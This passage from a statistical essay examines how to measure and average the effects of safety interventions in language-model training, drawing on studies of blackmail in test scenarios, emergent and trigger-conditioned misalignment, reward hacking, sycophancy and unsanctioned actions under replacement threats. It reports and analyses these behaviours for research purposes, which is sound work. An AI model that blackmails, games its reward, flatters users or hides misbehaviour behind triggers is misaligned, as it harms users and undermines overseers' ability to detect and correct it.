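with both arms measured at the same $t$. Plotting $\tau_t$ against $t$ gives an effect curve.

Suppose the invented lab gives all sixteen models the same ordinary fine-tuning after the point where the safety stage would come, and measures misbehaviour at three checkpoints. The figures used so far come from the last checkpoint.

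| Checkpoint | Effect in A | Effect in B | Main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −8 | −6 | −7 | 2 |
| Middle | −16 | +2 | −7 | 18 |
| Last | −20 | +10 | −5 | 30 |

Between the early checkpoint and the later one, the main effect barely changes, but the benefit in mixture A more than doubles and the benefit in mixture B becomes a harm. A lab that stopped at the early checkpoint would find that the intervention works about equally well in both mixtures.

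The lab now has 48 measurements, but still only sixteen runs. If pair A1 had an unusually good start, all three of its measurements probably reflect it. Saving more checkpoints shows the shape of the curve in these runs more clearly, but gives little information about how the curve would differ in new runs.

Real effect curves can bend too. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested a publicly released 120-billion-parameter model midtrained on documents about a constitution, a written statement of the values the model should have. The control model was trained on ordinary text instead. The test scenario gives the model a strong incentive to blackmail someone.

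| Stage | Control: blackmail (%) | Midtrained: blackmail (%) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19 | 0 | −19 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 37 | 31.5 | −5.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45 | 32.5 | −12.5 |

The effect more than doubled between the last two stages because the control model got worse. The midtrained model hardly changed, so someone tracking only that model would have missed the rebound. The rebound may be noise, though, because with 400 responses per model, chance alone could move either of the last two effects by nearly seven points, before counting any variation between training runs. The first row is less comparable because it comes from the researchers who trained the models, not from Nutter and colleagues' own tests.

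Other effects disappear or reverse with further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to show compassion for animals, using either documents or question-and-answer pairs. The document version scored 77% on their test and the question-and-answer version scored 40%. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the document version no longer had an advantage. In Lu and colleagues' two branches, safety text appears to lower refusals by about one point when measured just after fine-tuning, but raises them by about seven when measured after preference optimisation.

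When an intervention enters training is a separate factor from when its effect is measured. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, introduced the same kinds of safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. With ordinary text generation, the models that received safety data from 20% or 60% onward were the safest, both as base models and after instruction tuning. With a generation method that discards continuations the model associates with harmful content, introducing the data at the start worked best. An earlier start also gives the model more safety data in total, but quantity alone doesn't explain the results, since more safety data did not consistently make the models safer.

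Nutter and colleagues found that timing can also change an intervention's side effects. They trained several checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter model on the same synthetic documents, then added each resulting weight change to the finished model. The finished model alone scored 61.3 out of 100 for how decisively it preferred one option to another. Adding the weight change learned before instruction tuning gave a score of 63.4, while adding those learned at later checkpoints lowered the score to between 31.9 and 44.2.

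### Choosing the checkpoint after seeing the results

An effect curve offers many numbers to report, and a researcher who picks the most favourable will exaggerate the effect on average. Suppose the true effect is $\tau$ at each of $K$ checkpoints, and the measured effects have normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ between any two checkpoints. If a lower number is better, the expected value of the best-looking result is

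$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_k \hat{\tau}_k\right] = \tau - m_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five checkpoints and 1.54 for ten. With a true effect of −5 points, errors of 3 points and five unrelated checkpoints, the researcher will report −8.5 on average. An intervention that does nothing will appear to lower misbehaviour by 3.5 points.

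Errors at different checkpoints of the same runs are usually correlated, which reduces the bias. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, making the average reported effect −6.7. But the error that all the checkpoints share shifts the whole curve up or down, and choosing a different checkpoint doesn't remove it.

Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts corrects for luck in the first test, but misbehaviour may still have dipped by chance at that point in that run, and the next run may not repeat the dip. Fixing the checkpoint in advance avoids both problems. A lab that always releases its best-scoring checkpoint can treat that choice as part of the training recipe, provided it chooses the same way with and without the intervention.

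### Documents about AI in two training pipelines

Two experiments with the same source of documents show how hard it is to compare effects across pipelines when each arm has one run. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models that train on text about misbehaving AI become more likely to misbehave themselves. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Some questions came from articles and had matching synthetic documents in the training data. Others came from a textbook and had none. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

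| Training data | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions and the model trained with aligned documents on 9%, so the benefit shrank from 36 points to 25. The effect of the misaligned documents changed sign. They had raised misalignment by six points in the base model, but after post-training the model trained with them was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training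 to target. When they added misaligned documents only late in training, some of the increase in misalignment survived post-training.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported a larger test of the idea in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* The test used three runs of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One run had midtraining on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another had midtraining on the same amount of the misaligned documents, and the third had neither. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

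On Tice and colleagues' questions, the run with aligned documents did best and the run with misaligned documents worst, but the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. They were even smaller on the textbook questions, which are further from the training documents. The aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores on five of seven chat evaluations. The exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the aligned documents gave better results, and a benchmark of concern for human well-being, where the misaligned documents did. The three runs did not differ significantly on average on tests in which the model acts as an agent.

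The effect of misaligned documents also depended on the checkpoint. During reinforcement learning, the question-answering scores of the run trained with these documents rose and then fell, while those of the other two runs stayed level or declined slightly. The measured harm was therefore smaller partway through than at the start or the end. Alignment improved during reinforcement learning on all but one of the chat evaluations, and OpenAI concluded that, on evaluations unlike the training documents, reinforcement learning mattered more than the choice of documents.

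On multiple-choice questions, the only kind Tice and colleagues used, OpenAI found the same order, so its result is not a failed replication. The pipelines also differ in model size, number of documents and post-training, which included well over 100,000 safety examples in one experiment and none in the other. Nobody can tell which of these differences made the gaps smaller.

With only one run per arm, it is also impossible to separate the effect of the documents from chance differences between the runs. If the documents had no effect on the multiple-choice questions, the three runs would still fall in the predicted order one time in six. The order is therefore weak evidence alone, but Tice and colleagues' results make it much stronger. The two exceptions among OpenAI's chat evaluations have no such support. The documents' effect could really change sign with the kind of test, or the two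 runs could have differed by chance. The lack of a difference on the agent tests is just as hard to interpret, because chance could hide a real benefit of a few points in a single pair of runs.

Tice and colleagues could not repeat runs with new seeds either, because each pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Their error bars cover only eight ways of wording and ordering the questions. The 36-point fall is still unlikely to be due to chance, because it recurred on the textbook questions and aligned documents also helped in separately trained models that received them only near the end of training. After post-training, the model that received them throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that received them only in the last 1% of training. The evidence for the six-point rise from misaligned documents is much weaker, because the rise did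 not appear on the textbook questions.

### Emergent misalignment and the form of the data

The data is easier to vary in studies of emergent misalignment, so researchers have done it more often there. Insecure code can cause this misalignment, but so can other narrow sets of bad examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the content of the examples and changed their format. For instance, they turned bad medical advice into code, so that a wrong answer about who may donate blood became part of a program. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. Across the models and datasets they tested, the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

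The test questions may partly explain the gap between the formats. Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves more on questions whose representations in the original model are closer to those of the fine-tuning data (the average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73). The standard test questions are conversational, so they resemble requests for advice more than requests for code. Programming questions might show a smaller or even reversed gap.

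The proportions of the pretraining data can matter for one task and not another. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built an artificial language in which every task has two coherent answers, one of them labelled misaligned. They pretrained a small model on both kinds of answer, taught it to always give the aligned one, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one domain (the artificial equivalent of a topic). They measured how far the misaligned answers spread to other domains.

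| Misaligned share of pretraining data | Spread on the easiest task | Spread on the hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 15–18% | about 7% |
| 100% | 15–18% | about 15% |

Pretraining on more misaligned answers roughly doubled the spread of misalignment beyond the fine-tuning domain on the hardest task, but had little effect on the easiest. On the hardest task, the spread also rose from 20% to 37% of the misalignment in the fine-tuning domain, so the increase does not only reflect the task becoming easier to corrupt. The setting gives unusually good control over the data, but the "misaligned" answers are harmless strings of symbols, so the result may not carry over to real misbehaviour.

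The way an effect changes across checkpoints can depend on an unintended difference in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again, and tested every 25th checkpoint. Misalignment rose in the first phase, fell within 40 good examples and did not return in the third phase. The resistance that the good advice seemed to produce depended on answer length. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the third phase made the model misaligned again.

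In contrast to these results, the choice of learning-rate schedule made little difference in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). The schedule sets how large the updates are as training proceeds. The researchers fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several schedules. They looked for a schedule that learned the advice at least as well as another, judged by training loss, but left the model better behaved in general. They measured the largest such gap in alignment scores between any two runs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

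With 24 test questions, the largest gap was between about 10 and 19 points, depending on the questions and the scoring. With 200 or more questions, it was between about 1.5 and 4 points. Picking the largest of many noisy gaps overstates the true gap on average, just as picking the best of several checkpoints overstates how good it is. Using more questions reduces the noise. A researcher with only 24 questions could easily have reported that one schedule prevents emergent misalignment.

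The comparison holds training loss roughly constant. In most of the models and datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, misalignment rose as training loss fell. A schedule that learns more slowly could therefore still give a better-behaved model at a fixed step, because that model has learned less of the bad advice. For this one model and dataset, averaging over schedules discards little information as long as the runs have reached a similar loss.

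## When an average effect is worth reporting

Statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether an average effect means anything when the simple effects differ greatly. Some hold that researchers should not test or interpret a main effect when an interaction is present. Others reply that an average over a stated population is a legitimate quantity even when there are interactions, and that some decisions depend on it.

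### The case against main effects

In *A Reformulation of Linear Models* (1977), the statistician John Nelder argued that a main effect is not separate from the interaction, because both come from the same cell means. He called main effects "marginal" to the interaction. If a statistical model already gives every cell its own mean, adding main effects explains nothing more.

Many programs nevertheless print a test of the main effect beside the test of the interaction. For the sixteen invented runs, this test would compare the full table with a model in which the intervention has different effects in the two mixtures, but those effects cancel exactly at equal weights. Nelder thought such models were of no practical interest and preferred to ask whether the main effect is larger than the interaction alone would lead one to expect. In the sixteen runs it isn't. If mixtures A and B were random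 draws from a large collection with an average effect of zero, simple effects of −20 and +10 would imply a standard error of 15 points for their mean. The observed mean of −5 is well within one standard error of zero.

Venables (2000), in *Exegeses on Linear Models*, objected to main effects more bluntly. He found it hard to see why a main effect should interest anyone if the effect of changing one factor depends on the level of another. He added that what a routine test of main effects tests depends on the design of the experiment. Suppose the lab had trained twelve pairs on mixture A and four on mixture B, with the same cell means. A routine test would then concern an average of −12.5 instead of −5, only because the lab trained more pairs on A. The "Type III sums of squares" option always tests the equal-weight average, but Venables thought that choice just as arbitrary, and he worried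 that the option would encourage people to ignore interactions altogether.

Automatic tests can also miss a real main effect. Murray Aitkin, in the discussion printed with Nelder's paper, described a survey that classified about 1,300 people by sex and religion. Four programs had given four different analyses of the same data. When Aitkin left out the negligible interaction, the effects of sex and religion were both significant well beyond the 1% level. When one program adjusted the effect of sex for the interaction, that effect was no longer significant even at the 2.5% level.

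### The case for averages over a stated population

Causal inference starts from units rather than from a model. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) follows the framework of Dasgupta and colleagues, in which each unit $i$ has one potential outcome $Y_i(z)$ for every combination $z$ of factor levels. If the units are $n$ planned training runs, the mean outcome under a combination is

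$$\bar{Y}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i(z)$$

The main effect is still the equal-weight average of the simple effects, but it is now defined from these means instead of the observed cell means. This definition doesn't assume that the intervention has the same effect in both mixtures or on every unit. The average is therefore well defined even when the interaction is large, which answers the objection that a main effect is meaningless. It may still not be useful to report.

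Several people who commented on Nelder's paper gave cases in which an average effect is useful. John Tukey imagined a company choosing between two flavours for a brand of confectionery. Men and women may have quite different preferences, but the company will still want to know which flavour will sell better in total. James Frane and Robert Jennrich described two laboratories that must use the same type of chemical analyser. One type may be cheaper to run in the first laboratory and the other in the second, but the buyer wants the lowest total cost.

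Tukey also objected to judging a main effect against the size of the interaction, because that treats the two sexes as a sample from a larger number of sexes. The same objection applies to the standard error of 15 points if the lab will only ever use mixtures A and B. In that case, only the noise in the sixteen runs makes the average of −5 uncertain. But if the two mixtures are a sample of many that the lab may use later, the uncertainty is at least as large as Nelder's comparison suggests, and two mixtures are far too few to estimate the average well.

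Nelder conceded that a researcher may want to predict an average after fitting a model with an interaction, and said that his strong statement was only about fitting models. He still doubted that zero was an especially interesting value to test against, and asked why one should not simply choose the analyser that minimises costs.

Nelder and Venables are right that a main effect is a poor description of how an intervention works when the simple effects differ greatly, even if it is statistically significant, but their critics are also right that somebody who has to make one choice for a known mix of settings needs the average. Venables allowed exceptions, though he thought them extremely rare. Such exceptions are probably more common in model training, where a lab often has to settle on a single recipe.

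Dennis Lindley added in the same discussion that the choice of factors determines what counts as a main effect. Suppose there are two prompt formats, and a model misbehaves only when the test prompt has the same format as its fine-tuning examples. In a table of training format against test format, neither factor has a main effect and the interaction is large. If the researcher replaces test format with a factor for whether the two formats match, the same four numbers give a large main effect of matching and no interaction. Nelder replied that such recoding may make no practical sense, and often it doesn't. Here it explains the results better, so a large interaction can be a reason to look for a more useful factor.

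### When the average settles a decision

Suppose a lab must decide whether to add an intervention to all its future runs. Let $w_k$ be the share of those runs that will use setting $k$, and let $\tau_k$ be the simple effect there, where a negative number means less misbehaviour. Adding the intervention everywhere changes the mean rate of misbehaviour by

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = \sum_k w_k \tau_k$$

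If an intervention costs nothing and its average effect is negative, where negative means improvement, the lab should add it. Knowing the separate simple effects would not change that decision. This holds only if the weights in the average match future use, the lab makes the same choice in every setting, and a point of improvement in one setting makes up for a point of harm in another.

The weights don't have to be exact. Based on the sixteen runs, the intervention is worthwhile if the lab will use mixture A for more than a third of its future runs. A lab that expects to use mixture A for 50% to 90% of them can decide without a better forecast. If the expected range is 20% to 50%, the lab needs a better forecast even if it has measured both simple effects perfectly, because that range includes one third.

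If the lab can choose separately for each setting, it should use the intervention only where it helps. The change is then

$$\Delta_{\text{separate}} = \sum_k w_k \min(\tau_k, 0)$$

With equal weights, the lab would gain 10 points by using the intervention only in mixture A, compared with 5 by using it in both. Choosing separately for each setting is never worse on this measure than the best single choice, and it is better only if the intervention helps in some settings and harms in others.

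A lab can look up the simple effect for the data mixture it is about to use, but it can't know before training whether the intervention will work well with a new seed. An average over seeds is therefore often the right guide to a decision, even when the effect varies a lot between seeds, but averaging over mixtures usually discards information the lab could have used.

Harm and benefit may also fail to offset each other. Suppose the lab refuses to release any model that misbehaves on more than 45% of test prompts. All eight untreated models in the example meet this limit, but one of the eight treated models misbehaves on 46%, so the lab can't release it, even though the intervention lowers average misbehaviour by 5 points. Averages are even harder to defend when the people harmed aren't the ones who benefit, or when the settings involve different kinds of misbehaviour. By contrast, Tukey's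 company could add up its sales to men and women because money from either was worth the same to it.

### Differences in size and differences in sign

Most of these problems are worst when the simple effects have opposite signs. If an intervention helps in every setting, the average has the right sign whatever the weights, and choosing separately for each setting would lead to the same decision. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, for example, safety text helped on all three test sets.

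If an intervention takes resources, the relevant threshold is the smallest effect that justifies using them, rather than zero. Suppose a safety stage is worth the compute only if it lowers misbehaviour by at least 5 points. Effects of −12 and −3 are both improvements, but only the first justifies the stage. A researcher can check for such differences by subtracting the required effect, −5, from each simple effect and comparing the signs of the results, here −7 and +2.

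An ordinary test of interaction asks whether the simple effects are equal. It can't distinguish effects of −20 and −5 from effects of −20 and +10. In *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets* (1985), Gail and Simon developed a test for opposite signs. They worked on medical trials, where a treatment that helps one group of patients and harms another usually matters more than one that helps both groups unequally. Write $\hat{\tau}_k$ for the estimated effect in setting $k$ and $s_k$ for its standard error. The test adds up the evidence for improvement and for harm separately:

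$$Q^- = \sum_{\hat{\tau}_k < 0} \frac{\hat{\tau}_k^2}{s_k^2} \qquad\qquad Q^+ = \sum_{\hat{\tau}_k > 0} \frac{\hat{\tau}_k^2}{s_k^2}$$

The test statistic is the smaller of the two sums, so it is large only if there is good evidence for both positive and negative effects. At the 5% level it must exceed 2.71 for two settings, 4.23 for three and 5.43 for four. If all the estimates have the same sign, one sum is zero and the test cannot detect a sign change, however much the effects differ in size.

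In the sixteen runs, the standard error is about 2.6 points in each mixture. The sum is 60 for improvement in A and 15 for harm in B. The test statistic is the smaller sum, 15, which is far above the critical value of 2.71. That critical value is correct only if the standard errors are accurate, which is doubtful with four pairs per mixture. A t-test that allows for this gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.015 for the harm in B, which is still fairly strong evidence.

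The Gail–Simon test needs only the effect estimates and their standard errors, which are the inputs to Held's R function *gailSimon*. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* applies the test to differences between proportions, which suits misbehaviour rates. But with one run per arm, the standard errors leave out variation between training runs, and that variation can make the test falsely indicate a sign change.

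*A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions* (Piantadosi and Gail, 1993) offers an alternative that uses only the most extreme results in each direction. It is more likely than the older test to detect harm that occurs in only a few settings, so it is often the better choice for a safety team worried about one bad setting among many. The older test does better if the harm is spread over several settings. With either test, failing to find a sign change is weak evidence that there is none. For example, if the true harm in mixture B were 3 points and the estimate matched it exactly, the test statistic would be only about 1.35.

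### An average over four kinds of misbehaviour

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that consistency training had large effects in opposite directions. This method teaches a model to give similar outputs for related prompts or repeated attempts. It is easy to apply at scale because it needs few or no human-written answers. But a model can be consistently wrong, so Africa and Mani studied what happens when the training makes a bad behaviour more consistent.

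They first fine-tuned models to misbehave in one of four ways. Some models learned reward hacking, which means gaming the way a task is scored. Some learned sycophancy, here agreeing when a user gives a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Others relied on a spurious correlation between mentions of "ambiance" in a restaurant review and a positive rating, and a fourth group showed emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice. Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods to seven base models of between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They used five seeds for each of the smaller models and one for the largest, and they excluded runs in which the first stage had failed to produce the misbehaviour. (They count 602 runs, but the numbers in their significance tests add up to 682, apparently because the smaller total includes only half the runs for two of the methods.)

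Those two methods, activation consistency training (ACT) and bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), use pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair is plain and the other contains something that tends to trigger the misbehaviour, such as a user's own wrong answer. ACT trains the model to have similar internal activations for both prompts, while BCT trains it to give similar answers. The main results for the two methods, with 20 runs in each cell, are changes in the rate of misbehaviour in percentage points:

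| Misbehaviour | ACT: mean change | ACT: runs that improved | BCT: mean change | BCT: runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 100% | −48.5 | 95% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 | 95% |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | 30% | −13.2 | 70% |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 10% | +10.0 | 35% |

The equal-weight mean change for ACT is −11.0. A reader who saw only that number would think ACT makes models moderately safer, and would not learn that it made sycophancy worse in nearly every run. The mean is also negative only because of reward hacking, as the other three changes average +3.7.

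This average meets none of the three conditions for guiding a decision. Nobody has shown that the four kinds of misbehaviour are equally common in models that labs want to correct. A lab can test for sycophancy before it decides whether to use ACT, so it doesn't have to make one choice for all four. There is also no obvious reason why a one-point drop in reward hacking should make up for a one-point rise in sycophancy.

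The large changes may also come from a loss of general ability. In the results by method, models scored 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. They scored about 52% after the other five methods, but an overall summary in the same appendix gives those five a mean of only 37%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A model that has lost much of its ability may be unable to exploit a scoring system or correct a user's arithmetic. It would then show less reward hacking and more sycophancy without any change in what might be called its values.

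Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses brittle misbehaviour and strengthens stable misbehaviour. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacking takes many forms. They found that the training answers a small and a large model produced for the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This fits the proposal, but with only four kinds of misbehaviour, many other differences between them could explain the results equally well.

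Their results also differ from earlier work by Irpan and colleagues, in which ACT reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that the earlier study used ordinary models, which mostly gave non-sycophantic answers to plain prompts. Making such a model consistent leads it to give those good answers to prompts with a trigger too. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so consistency could spread the bad answers instead. Both findings can be correct, but their average would not describe either kind of model.

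Sycophancy also depended on the starting model in a comparison of two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model and one its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The figures are means over 25 runs, five seeds for each of the five methods other than ACT and BCT. Those five methods train the model on its own answers.

| Misbehaviour | Base model (points) | Instruction-tuned model (points) |
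|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.8 | −0.2 |
| Reward hacking | −16.0 | −14.9 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| Emergent misalignment | −2.6 | −0.3 |

Averaging over the two models loses almost no information for reward hacking, but for sycophancy the average of +9.8 is about ten points off for each model. The instruction-tuned model's −0.2 is itself an average over five methods. One of them, Diverse-Decoding, lowered sycophancy by 6.0 points, so the other four must have raised it by a little over one point on average.

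Model size reversed the effect on reward hacking. The same five methods lowered it by an average of 9.1 points in models of up to 20 billion parameters. In 70-billion-parameter models, it rose by an average of 23.0 points and fell in none of the ten runs. Those ten runs involved only two base models and one seed, so the reversal needs replication. Pooling them with the 125 runs on smaller models would give a mean change of −6.7 points, which would still look like an improvement because most of the runs used smaller models.

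### Counting the runs that improved

Because the standard deviations were often larger than the means, Africa and Mani chose as their main summary the percentage of runs in which misbehaviour fell, which they call sign consistency. A value of 50% is meant to indicate no systematic effect. This measure is less sensitive to a few extreme runs than the mean, and it is a better guide to whether a lab's next run is likely to improve.

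However, it doesn't measure the size of the change. Compared with simple self-training, Diverse-Decoding reduced sycophancy in only 42% of runs, but the mean change was −1.7 points, a small improvement. The falls in that minority of runs were evidently large enough to outweigh the rises in others. Which number matters more depends on whether the lab cares about the total amount of sycophancy or about the chance of making a given model worse.

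If the changes are roughly normally distributed with mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected share of runs that improve is

$$P(\text{change} < 0) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Diverse-Decoding on reward hacking, the mean of −27.7 and standard deviation of 28.6 predict that 83% of runs will improve, close to the reported 80%. In such a case, sign consistency adds little to the mean and standard deviation. It also depends on how precisely the researchers measure each run, since noisier measurements push it towards 50% even if the intervention's true effects stay the same.

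The formula fails badly for Self-Confidence, a method that trains the model on the most confident of its own answers. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points on average with a standard deviation of 12.0, so the formula gives about 36% of runs improving, but only 12% did. Runs with no change could help explain this, because sign consistency counts them with the runs that got worse. Low sign consistency therefore doesn't prove that most of the other runs got worse. Separate counts of runs that improved, stayed the same and got worse would remove the ambiguity.

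Sign consistency is also an average, so it can hide an interaction just as a mean can. Across all seven methods, 49.7% of runs showed a weaker spurious correlation, which Africa and Mani describe as genuine neutrality. But ACT weakened the correlation in 30% of its runs and BCT in 70%, with mean changes of +9.5 and −13.2 points. With 20 runs, neither percentage differs significantly from 50%, so the contrast may be chance. Either way, the overall figure cannot distinguish methods that do nothing from methods with opposite effects.

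The average also depends on which runs are included. For Diverse-Decoding on reward hacking, the main text also gives a sign consistency of 74% and a mean of −21.5, while the tables of means and of self-training comparisons give 80% and −27.7. The significance tests list 27 runs for this method, but the tables appear to use only the 25 runs on smaller models. Both percentages would fit 20 improved runs, out of 27 and 25 respectively. The two extra runs are presumably those on the 70-billion-parameter models, in which case reward hacking rose by about 56 points on average in those two runs. The sign consistency doesn't reflect the size of that increase, because it would have fallen just as much if reward hacking had risen by one point in each of the two.

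### Harm that ordinary prompts do not reveal

A set of test prompts also assigns weights to the settings in which people use a model, because those settings include the prompts people give it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found models that behaved well on standard test questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the data that had taught them to misbehave. One of the three interventions they studied against emergent misalignment was mixing the harmful training data with harmless data.

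In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. They then asked the same test questions with and without an instruction to fill in a code template and format the answer as a Python string. They averaged the percentages of misaligned answers over three seeds.

| Model | No instruction, any mixture with up to 90% insecure code | Coding instruction, 20% insecure code | Coding instruction, 90% insecure code |
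|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A researcher who used only the ordinary questions would conclude that harmless data had almost eliminated the problem. More seeds or a table of results for each question would not correct this. The average over ordinary questions is accurate, but it excludes the coding prompts.

Even if the average gave these prompts a realistic weight, it might not make the problem obvious. Suppose that 1% of the prompts users send resemble the coding instruction. For GPT-4o trained with 20% insecure code, the overall rate of misaligned answers would then be at most $0.99 \times 0.4 + 0.01 \times 22.3 \approx 0.6\%$. That could be a fair estimate of how often users encounter the problem, but at least a third of the misaligned answers would come from that 1% of prompts. Users of a company's coding assistant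 might send such prompts constantly, and an attacker who knew the trigger could use it every time.

The trigger can look harmless. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. It gave them 4.3% of the time when the question "How do I make a quick buck?" ended with "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Its score on a separate test of truthfulness matched the original model's, so the misalignment didn't show up there either.

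Even an average over prompts that contain the trigger can mislead. With the coding instruction, the overall rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the low point did not overlap.

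The interventions were still useful, because they often eliminated misbehaviour on ordinary prompts and reduced it on prompts with triggers. To measure how much they help, a researcher needs to know what the harmful training data looked like and write test prompts that resemble it. The researcher can then treat resemblance as a factor, as in the example of matching formats, and report one effect for prompts that resemble the harmful data and another for prompts that don't.

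## How the measurement scale creates or removes an interaction

Suppose an intervention lowers misbehaviour from 50% to 30% in one setting and from 10% to 4.5% in another. Whether this counts as an interaction depends on the scale. The first fall is nearly four times as large in percentage points, but the odds ratios are almost identical.

### Points, ratios and odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A rate of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and a rate of 10% to odds of 1/9. An odds ratio divides the odds with the intervention by the odds without it. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds:

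$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Adding $\Delta$ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{\Delta}$. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of how language models perform under increasing load, uses the log-odds scale because the contributions of different factors are additive on it.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour without and with | 50% → 30% | 10% → 4.5% |
| Change in points | −20 | −5.5 |
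| Ratio of rates | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Odds ratio | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Change in log-odds | −0.85 | −0.86 |

The intervention works better in setting 1 when measured by the difference in percentage points, better in setting 2 when measured by the ratio of bad-behaviour rates, and equally well in both when measured by the odds ratio. The rates of good behaviour rise by a factor of 1.40 in setting 1 and 1.06 in setting 2, so the ratio of those rates favours setting 1 again. A ratio of rates therefore depends on whether one counts the bad answers or the good ones. Mindel Sheps proposed a solution to this problem in 1958, and *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) shows that her preferred version of the ratio stays stable between groups of patients under certain conditions. Odds ratios avoid the problem because counting good answers instead of bad ones only inverts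 the ratio.

At the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, measured how features of a test scenario, such as a threat to replace the AI, changed the rate at which 23 language models took unsanctioned actions. They prefer odds ratios to percentage points, on the grounds that a rise from 1% to 5% is a much more significant relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. They give four changes that all roughly double the odds:

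| Change in rate | Points | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 2% | +1 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 5% → 10% | +5 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| 33% → 50% | +17 | 1.52 | 2.03 |
| 96% → 98% | +2 | 1.02 | 2.04 |

A simple example shows why these changes might have the same cause. Suppose each prompt has a random strength of temptation, and the model misbehaves when the temptation exceeds a threshold. An intervention that raises the threshold by a fixed amount changes the rate of misbehavior a lot if many prompts lie near the threshold, and very little if almost none do. If the temptations follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve), the intervention produces the same change in log-odds, and therefore the same odds ratio, at every starting rate. Nobody has shown that temptations in real models follow this distribution, so equal odds ratios are only weak evidence of a common mechanism.

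### Floors and ceilings

A rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. If the misbehaviour rate is already 3%, an intervention can lower it by at most three percentage points. For example, the GPT-4o models of Dubiński and colleagues gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions but to over 22% of those with a coding instruction. A further intervention that eliminated all misalignment would have a negligible measured effect on the ordinary questions and a large one on those with the coding instruction.

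The same problem affects comparisons between behaviours. In Africa and Mani's experiments, activation consistency training lowered reward hacking by 55.2 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 17.2. These changes alone don't show which behaviour the method reduces more effectively. If emergent misalignment started at 20%, a fall of 17.2 points would leave it at 2.8%, but if reward hacking started at 90%, a fall of 55.2 points would still leave it at 34.8%.

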